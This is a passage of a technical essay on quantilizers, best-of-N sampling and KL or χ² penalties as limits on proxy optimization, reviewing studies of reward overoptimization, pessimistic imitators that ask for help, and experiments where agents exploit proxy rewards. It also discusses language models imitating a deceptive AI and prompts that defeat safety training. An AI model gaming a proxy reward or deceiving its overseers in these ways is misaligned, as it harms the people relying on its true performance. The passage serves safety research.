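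The experiment supports the claims that an imitator allows simple behavior and that optimization finds it. It doesn't show that near-optimal behavior is simple. As the paper acknowledges, silence is simple for other reasons, and the only harm was some rude teaching. The conference version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), draws the same conclusions.

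### What carries over to quantilizers

The budget, the waiting strategy and the experiment all concern penalties on KL divergence, which limit the average log-ratio, whereas a quantilizer limits every ratio. The central step of the proof is that at least 2^(−Δ) of ξ's weight is on policies that score above v. This step concerns only the learner, so it applies to both KL penalties and quantilizers.

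Suppose a quantilizer ranks whole policies by expected U and uses ξ's weights as its base distribution. If q is at most 2^(−Δ), every policy it can select scores above v, and the paper assumes that all such policies are unacceptably risky. If q is larger, the quantilizer selects one of these policies with probability at least 2^(−Δ)/q. The trusted people would never behave that way, so a bound calculated from their true behavior would have put the risk at zero.

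How bad this is depends on Δ. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 follows them about once in ten million decisions, and a real search program would take far more than 30 bits. The experiment's budgets correspond to very small values of q. A quantilizer's divergence from its base is at most ln(1/q), so 10 nats corresponds to q = 1/22,026 and 20 nats to about one in 485 million. The theorem alone is therefore little cause for alarm at moderate values of q, but 2^(−Δ) is only a minimum for one kind of behavior. A quantilizer's safety depends on the learner's total probability for all highly rated non-human behavior in a new situation, and the theorem puts no upper limit on that total.

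Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, are much less worried about imitation without optimization. They argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor and easily recognizable imitation.

One of the six counterarguments they reject is that the learner will take seriously a hypothesis in which outside intelligences produce the data and insert well-timed mistakes. They reply that a good predictor will give this hypothesis little weight because it is more complicated than its rivals. That may be enough when someone samples directly from the imitator, but a quantilizer can multiply the weight by up to 1/q. At q = 0.0001, a probability of one in a million can become as high as one in a hundred.

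### Prompts that narrow the base distribution

In practice, the most likely source of γ̂ is a large language model. Adam Jermyn's 2022 essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting such a model to act as a good person, drawing about 1/q answers and keeping the best one. This takes 1/q times as much computation as a single answer and adds only log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so Jermyn doubts that it can compete with using a larger model.

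He also worries that, as q falls, some of the selected answers may not come from an imagined person, because a language model can also imitate a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. As with the program that the trader writes on one day in 10,000, the quantilizer selects such answers every time if q is small enough and U ranks them highest.

If 10% of the answers are dangerous, no choice of q makes the system safe, so the commenter who thought an unsafe training distribution mattered more than filtering is right. If one in a billion is dangerous, moderate filtering adds little risk. Jermyn's trade-off matters only between these extremes.

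Another commenter pointed out that operators can skip the repeated sampling if the training data include a score for each example, as records of video games do. They can instead ask the model for behavior whose score is in the top 5% of those recorded. If the model has learned the connection between scores and behavior, one sample is a draw from a quantilizer with q = 0.05. If they ask for a score higher than any on record, the sample can no longer be interpreted this way, because it depends entirely on how the model extrapolates.

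Prompting itself is a form of selection. In a short note, *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey observes that models like GPT-3 generate human-like text and so count as quantilizers, but with a very low q, equal to the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. The reason is the definition of conditional probability:

P(answer | prompt) = P(prompt and answer)/P(prompt) ≤ P(answer)/P(prompt)

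Here P(answer) is the probability that the answer appears in human text, averaged over all prompts. If a 25-word prompt carries four bits of information per word, its probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so the rarity of harmful text in general does not guarantee that it is rare after this prompt.

That is a worst case, in which the harmful text is concentrated among the prompt's continuations. People who describe themselves as good and start to explain a plan may continue as harmlessly as anyone else. But the operators need evidence about those continuations, and for an unusual prompt the training data may contain none. The prompt is then an unprecedented event in the sense of the theorem, and the model's output depends on how it generalizes.

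### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It ranks the candidate models by their current weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability a human chooses the action instead.

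Suppose the imitator keeps two models. They disagree about trades D, E and K, and U ranks trade K highest.

| | D | E | K | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Second model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Average, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes trade K every time if it uses the average, but can't make it at all if it uses the pessimistic probabilities.

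If α is less than δ times the true human model's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model is kept at every step. When it is kept, the pessimistic imitator's probability for each action is no higher than the human's, so a limit on KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator) is at least as strict as the same limit on KL(agent‖human).

The result suits quantilizers even better. If γ⁻ is the pessimistic distribution and the agent keeps Q(a) ≤ γ⁻(a)/q, then

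Q(a) ≤ γ⁻(a)/q ≤ γ(a)/q

and the original cost bound holds relative to true human behavior, with no error term. The agent shouldn't rescale γ⁻ to add up to 1 first, since that would raise the ceilings again. It doesn't need to, because it needs only a total of q to fill its choices. In the example the kept models agree on 0.7 of the probability, so the quantilizer with q = 0.1 never has to ask for help.

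Over a sequence, the errors at each step are all in the safe direction, but the kept models agree on less of the probability as the sequence gets longer. If they agree on 99% at each step, they agree on 37% over 100 steps, which is well above the 1% needed for q = 0.01. If they agree on 95% at each step, they agree on only 0.6% over 100 steps, and the agent has to ask for help with 40% of plans.

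The drawback is that α must be tiny. If the shortest program for the human's behavior takes 1,000 bits, its starting weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be smaller still. The imitator therefore keeps a vast number of strange models, including many that match the human until a day when the exchange opens late. Their predictions for that day have almost nothing in common, so the agent has to ask for help. This is the right response to a new situation, but it requires a person who is available and knows what to do.

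Requests for help become rarer, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. The decline can be slow, because a probability of t^(−0.34) at step t satisfies this condition and is still about 0.9% after a million steps.

Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. A natural substitute is to train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models together cover every important hypothesis.

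*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a practical method of this kind. The user has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability of that output under each of the k models. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

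The algorithm's risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined. A quantilizer that used the algorithm's output as its base distribution would therefore have a risk of at most R/q times that average. For the two models in the table, with s = 1 and R = 3, the algorithm never returns trade K and gives no answer 2.7% of the time.

The method depends on overlap between the safe models, and Kalai and colleagues note that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The method also rejects most outputs to which only one model assigns high probability. Kalai and colleagues accept that this discards some superior answers, because the one model that favors them could also be malicious. Those answers may be much of the reason a quantilizer samples from the high-scoring tail. And if all the models learned from the same records,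 they may make the same error in a new situation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of prompts that defeat the safety training of many language models at once.

Other recent methods also hand control back to a person. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that tries to follow a mentor's policy and asks for help when it is unsure. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) change the agent's beliefs about reward instead of modifying the imitator. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of good results, it therefore sees an untried scheme as risking a large loss. A safe mentor takes over whenever the predicted value falls below a threshold. In the long run, the agent performs nearly as well as its best mentor, and it explores under a mentor's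 guidance less and less often.

In robotics, *TAIL-Safe* (2026) trains a monitor that scores each pair of situation and action by whether the training data indicate that a robot trained by imitation can finish its task from there. The method relies on safety varying smoothly, so that a movement between two safe ones is probably safe too. This is reasonable for a robot arm moving through familiar positions, but the theorem about unprecedented events concerns cases where a small change in circumstances, such as a late opening, could bring an entirely different policy into effect.

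Even a perfect pessimistic imitator would limit what an agent can achieve. In the forum discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if past rewards are a sound guide to a new situation, past behavior probably is too. The first reader thought that rewards apply more widely, since a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if no person would take the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this. They expect their method to allow performance somewhat beyond the human level, but they don't offer a way to reach the best performance possible.

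## Best-of-N sampling, divergence penalties and the experiments

Errors in a learned model of human behavior do not affect the cost bound if the operators treat the model itself as the base distribution γ, because every answer drawn from a language model is an exact sample from that model. Two separate questions remain: whether γ is safe, and which selection methods used in practice keep the cost bound relative to γ.

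### Why best-of-N keeps the bound

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from γ and returns the one with the highest proxy utility U. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe it as one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers after training. The method can return answer a only if at least one of the N draws is a. Each draw is a with probability γ(a), and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

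P(a) ≤ γ(a) + … + γ(a) = N·γ(a)

This is also the bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/N, and the rest of the proof is the same. The expected hidden cost of best-of-N is therefore at most N times that of the base distribution, however wrong U is.

The proof covers any rule that returns one of the N draws, whatever score it uses. For example, *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on best-of-N, subtracts a penalty for atypical answers from the score before picking the best. The factor is at most N whether or not the penalty works. The draws don't have to be independent, as long as each one taken alone has the distribution γ. The proof doesn't cover methods that revise the best answer so far and score the revision, because a revised answer is no longer a sample from γ.

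Best-of-N has a slightly lower average proxy score than a quantilizer with the same ceiling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) ranks answers by their percentile u under the proxy, from 0 to 1. The density of best-of-N is then N·uᴺ⁻¹, which rises gradually to N at u = 1, while a quantilizer's density is N across the whole top 1/N. Best-of-5 sometimes draws five mediocre trades, so its expected profit for the ten trades is 30.8, compared with 33 for the quantilizer with q = 0.2. It makes trade A nearly as often as the quantilizer does, 4.9% of the time compared with 5%.

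More draws can close this gap. Suppose the agent draws 100 answers and picks one of the best 20 at random. Answer a appears 100·γ(a) times on average, and the agent picks each copy with probability at most 1/20, so the cost factor is still at most 5. The average percentile is 89.6, compared with 83.3 for best-of-5 and 90 for the exact quantilizer, but the agent needs 20 times as many samples as best-of-5.

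The number of draws can also be random, provided it doesn't depend on what is drawn. The cost factor is then at most the average number of draws. Khalaf and colleagues propose such a method, Best-of-Poisson, for a different reason. If the proxy scores are percentiles, its KL divergence from γ is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same expected score. Best-of-N also has a lower KL divergence than quantilization. For example, best-of-4 diverges from γ by 0.64 nats and a quantilizer with q = 0.25 by 1.39. But both can make an answer up to four times as likely as it is under γ, so KL divergence is a poor guide to their worst-case cost.

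### Four answers or four candidates per step

With N = 4, an agent that writes an answer in ten steps can either write four whole answers and keep the best, or draw four candidates for each step and keep the best one before moving on. Both methods generate 40 steps of text, but the worst-case cost factor is 4 for whole answers and 4¹⁰, or about one million, for the stepwise method, because the factors multiply across repeated choices.

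Suppose a harmful answer consists of ten particular steps, each with a probability of 10% given the steps before it. The base model writes this answer once in 10 billion attempts, and best-of-4 on whole answers writes it at most once in 2.5 billion. If the proxy ranks each harmful step first, best-of-4 on each step takes each one with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and completes the answer about once in 43,000 attempts.

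To keep the stepwise factor at 4, the agent would have to draw an average of only 1.15 candidates per step. It could do this by drawing a second candidate about 15% of the time and otherwise accepting the first.

A stepwise method could imitate selection among whole sequences. Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a proposal for reinforcement learning experiments, describes a method that would give each action the probability it has among the base policy's sequences whose total reward exceeds a threshold. In a deterministic environment, this exactly reproduces a quantilizer over whole sequences. Kolb points out that it goes wrong when chance affects the outcome, because the agent chooses actions as though it will be lucky.

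The cost factor can then exceed 1/q. Suppose the human trader reaches a profit target on 10% of days. Good and bad mornings are equally likely, and the trader reaches the target on 19% of days with a good morning and 1% of days with a bad one. If a program samples only from the afternoons that reach the target, its cost factor is about 5 after a good morning and 100 after a bad one, although 1/q is 10. A quantilizer that ranks whole policies by expected profit avoids this, but Kolb considers it infeasible to break that rule down into probabilities for individual actions.

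### What a KL penalty allows

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model is then trained to get high predicted ratings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations as of 2026 use the KL penalty that Cohen and colleagues studied. That penalty can fail even when the base distribution is exact.

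Consider an agent that samples from γ 99% of the time and otherwise produces an outcome x whose base probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Its divergence from γ is

0.01 · ln(0.01/e⁻¹⁰⁰) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.954 − 0.010 = 0.944 nats

The cost factor is 0.01/e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴¹. KL divergence takes the logarithm of this ratio, about 95, and multiplies it by the 1% chance that the agent produces x. If x is a catastrophe, the agent causes it once in a hundred decisions. A quantilizer with the same divergence, 0.944 nats, has q = 0.39 and causes it about once in 10⁴³ decisions.

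The example depends on x being rare, but making catastrophes rarer under γ helps little. Within a budget of 1 nat, an agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to 9.5%. If the operators find a base distribution in which the catastrophe is a million times rarer, the agent can still raise its probability to 4.3%.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when an agent has an incentive to do something like this. The proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, some policies have arbitrarily high expected proxy utility and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, but no more true utility than the base model.

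Suppose the error X exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. If an agent moves 1% of its probability onto answers with an error above 1,000, which the base model produces once in a billion attempts, the average proxy utility rises by about 15 and the divergence from γ is 0.15 nats. If it instead moves 0.001% onto answers with an error above a million, the average again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The cost factor is 10⁷ in the first case and 10¹³ in the second, so the policy with the smaller divergence has the worse guarantee.

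These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues note that many other policies also score well and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and both meet certain further conditions on their tails.

Heavy-tailed error also undermines a quantilizer, though less severely. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that samples only answers with a proxy utility above a threshold, which amounts to quantilization. If the error X is independent of V and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns V to its base average. Suppose V follows a standard bell curve and the error has the same 1/t³ tail. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ can multiply expected harm by up to a million, yet it improves V by only about 0.03, because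 it picks answers with an error of around 100 or more. Without the error, it would improve V by 5.

A light-tailed error does not by itself guarantee a gain in V. In another of their examples, the error has a light tail and averages zero at every value of V. Its standard deviation is 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and the error is zero otherwise. Very high scores come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large positive errors, so the gain in V again disappears at high thresholds.

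To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random texts with each model and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors, though the random texts gave an ambiguous result for Starling. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, but using the best one they found 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far, and that future reward models could have heavier tails.

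### Between KL divergence and a cap

More recent work has looked for penalties that withstand heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order:

D_α(P‖γ) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ γ(a)·(P(a)/γ(a))^α

As the order α approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence. At order 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the cost factor. For a quantilizer whose top fraction q contains only whole actions, the divergence is ln(1/q) at every order.

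This allows a fair comparison of the penalties. At any order, a limit of 1 nat permits a quantilizer with q as low as 1/e, or about 0.37. The table shows how high an agent can raise the probability of a catastrophe within that limit.

| Base probability | KL divergence | Order 2 (χ² = 1.7) | Cap on the ratio (2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 0.13% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.3% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |
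| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.1% | 2.5 × 10⁻²² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴³ |

When the base probability falls, the agent's maximum probability falls in proportion under the cap, roughly with the square root of the base probability under the χ² limit, and hardly at all under the KL limit.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget of order above 1 keeps the expected reward finite for a class of heavy tails where a KL budget doesn't. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher orders reduced the growth of extreme scores and kept proxy and true reward closer together than KL did. Their class excludes power laws such as 1/t³, but the 1/t³ error has finite variance, which is enough for a χ² budget to bound its average. At χ² = 1.7, no policy can raise the average error by more than about 1.1.

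A χ² penalty can even restore the cost bound if the proxy has a limited range. Let U lie between 0 and R, and let the agent maximize expected U minus (β/2)·χ². Huang and colleagues give the solution:

P(a) = γ(a) · max(0, (U(a) − λ)/β)

λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It can't be lower than −β, so no action's ratio exceeds 1 + R/β. With a KL penalty of strength β, the solution is instead proportional to γ(a)·e^(U(a)/β), and the ratio can approach e^(R/β). For R/β = 10, the limits are 11 with the χ² penalty and about 22,000 with the KL penalty. If one answer has U = R and a base probability of one in a million, and all others have U = 0, the KL agent gives that answer about 2% of the time and the χ² agent about once in 91,000.

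The χ² ceiling applies only if the reward has an upper limit and training reaches the exact solution.

Laidlaw and colleagues bound the true reward instead of the cost. Suppose that proxy and true reward have a correlation r under the base policy. Measured in standard deviations under that policy, their theorem gives

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

A quantilizer has χ² = 1/q − 1. If r = 0.8 and the proxy follows a bell curve, q = 0.3 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.30 standard deviations. At q = 0.1 the guarantee falls to −0.06, so the operators can no longer rule out doing worse than the base policy. Stronger selection keeps raising the proxy, but past a certain point the possible error grows faster.

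### Overoptimization in single answers

The cost bound also explains why best-of-N eventually makes answers worse. Here the hidden cost is the reward model's squared error. If its average under γ is ε², its average under best-of-N is at most N·ε², so the average absolute error is at most √N·ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.1 at N = 4, 0.5 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 400, where it becomes vacuous. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows like √N·ε in some problems, up to logarithmic factors.

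They therefore propose an alternative that samples approximately from the χ² solution. It draws N answers to estimate λ, then accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. For a fixed β, its guarantee no longer weakens as N grows.

Their experiments used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry exam questions (MMLU) and harder mathematics problems (MATH). They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and resampled from them. The table gives the change in accuracy from the base model Phi-3-Mini, in percent, on two of the tasks with N = 8,192.

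| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, χ² method | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, χ² method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 |

With the smallest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first one. With the better reward models, best-of-N and the χ² method were often indistinguishable, and many of the differences between them were not statistically significant. The comparison favors the χ² method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but kept N fixed at 8,192.

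Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is inferior. They prove that it is optimal when methods are measured by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a method's answer to one from the base model. Best-of-N still gets worse at large N. Their remedy penalizes the total amount by which the agent's action probabilities exceed M times the base's, Σ max(0, P(a) − M·γ(a)), which is zero exactly when the cost factor is at most M. They prove that performance with this penalty doesn't decline as N grows.

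The disagreement comes from using different measures of success. Win rate is the less informative measure when there are hidden costs, because an agent that gives a slightly better answer 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% still has a win rate of 99%.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that the expected true reward of best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows, provided that true reward has an upper limit and is never negative. For example, suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile up to 0.95 and is zero above that. The average true value is 0.45 for the base model. Under best-of-N it peaks at 0.62 when N = 4 and falls to 0.07 when N = 50. A quantilizer with q = 0.31 averages 0.69, because it is less likely than best-of-4 to pick an answer from the worthless top 5%.

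They also tested this with real models. They used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. They then trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. In others the proxy was so poor that the unmodified base model did best. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of true rewards to find where the true reward peaks. That works for common errors, but a disaster that occurs once in a billion answers would probably not be in the sample.

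Several results from late 2026 explain when the decline sets in. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. Among scores above 2, correct answers outnumber incorrect ones by about 1.7 to 1. Above 6, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by 110 to 1. The paper derives a warning sign that needs only the proxy scores, though it was designed for proxies that separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

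The composition of the base distribution matters too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies training with an imperfect answer-checking program, which passes some incorrect, "hacked" answers. In a simplified simulation, correctness improved when 10% of answers were hacked at the start. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start.

### Carey's three games

Carey's 2019 experiment is the earliest of these and the only one explicitly about quantilization. Carey modified three standard tasks so that the proxy reward differed from the true reward.

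| Task | Human episodes | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right, at every step | −1 for every step until the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance traveled |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Agents that learned to maximize the proxy exploited it each time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the one-legged robot in Hopper leaned forward and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

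To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole human episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network on only those episodes to predict the player's action in each situation, a method called behavioral cloning. The plotted results include q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, and an imitator trained on all the episodes.

Every quantilizer achieved a higher true reward than the maximizer, but not all of them beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The proxy reward rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. Carey plots these scores but doesn't tabulate them. In *Quantilizers*, a description of the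 code, mtrazzi (2019) says that the quantilizer beat imitation on all three tasks, which doesn't match these results.

The guarantee assumes exact sampling, but these quantilizers learned from a limited set of recorded episodes, and the network only approximated the top fraction of those. At q = 0.01, the network learned from only about 38 episodes in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Strong selection worked only in Hopper, which had the most data, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so Carey's experiments don't show whether the amount of data was the reason.

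The network's approximation caused another problem in Hopper. The human players pushed each joint forward, backward or not at all, and the network predicted a probability for each option. The agent then applied the average of the three instead of sampling one. If players push forward half the time and backward half the time, the agent doesn't push. γ may give that action zero probability, so the cost factor has no limit.

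The guarantee would have been useful only in Video Pinball, because that was the only environment where the hidden part of the reward had an upper limit. But quantilization did best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee. The experiment is evidence that imitating the better demonstrations can prevent crude exploitation of a proxy, but it doesn't test the factor of 1/q.

### Sequences of actions, and agents that build agents

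Laidlaw and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements on sequences of decisions. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher values are better. The traffic and blood-sugar figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
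| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

The language model gives single answers, so penalizing actions is the same as penalizing visits in that setting. The evidence for penalizing visits comes from the other four settings. In the blood-sugar simulator, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still produce glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The KL penalty on actions measures only the small changes in dosage, and its best result was slightly worse than the base policy. A penalty on visits also measures the change in glucose.

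In some settings, even the best penalties missed much of the possible improvement. In the pandemic simulator, training directly on the true reward gave −2.65, compared with −11.2 for the best penalty. The reported results also use the penalty strengths that gave the highest true reward, which operators with only a proxy couldn't identify.

Huang et al. and Khalaf et al. measure single answers, while Carey's experiments and most of Laidlaw's involve sequences of actions. None of these studies tests agent creation, because no action in any of the experiments starts a new optimizer. The language models only produce text that another program scores, and the simulated agents can only do things such as move joints, steer cars and set insulin doses.

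An experiment could test the doubtful assumption that a created agent does the same harm regardless of what creates it. It could use a coding model that starts a separate search program in a known share of its runs, say 1%. Under best-of-10 sampling, that share would be at most 10%. The experimenters could compare the damage per program under the base distribution γ with the damage per program under best-of-10, where the proxy used to choose among samples rewards speed and so favors runs that skip checks.
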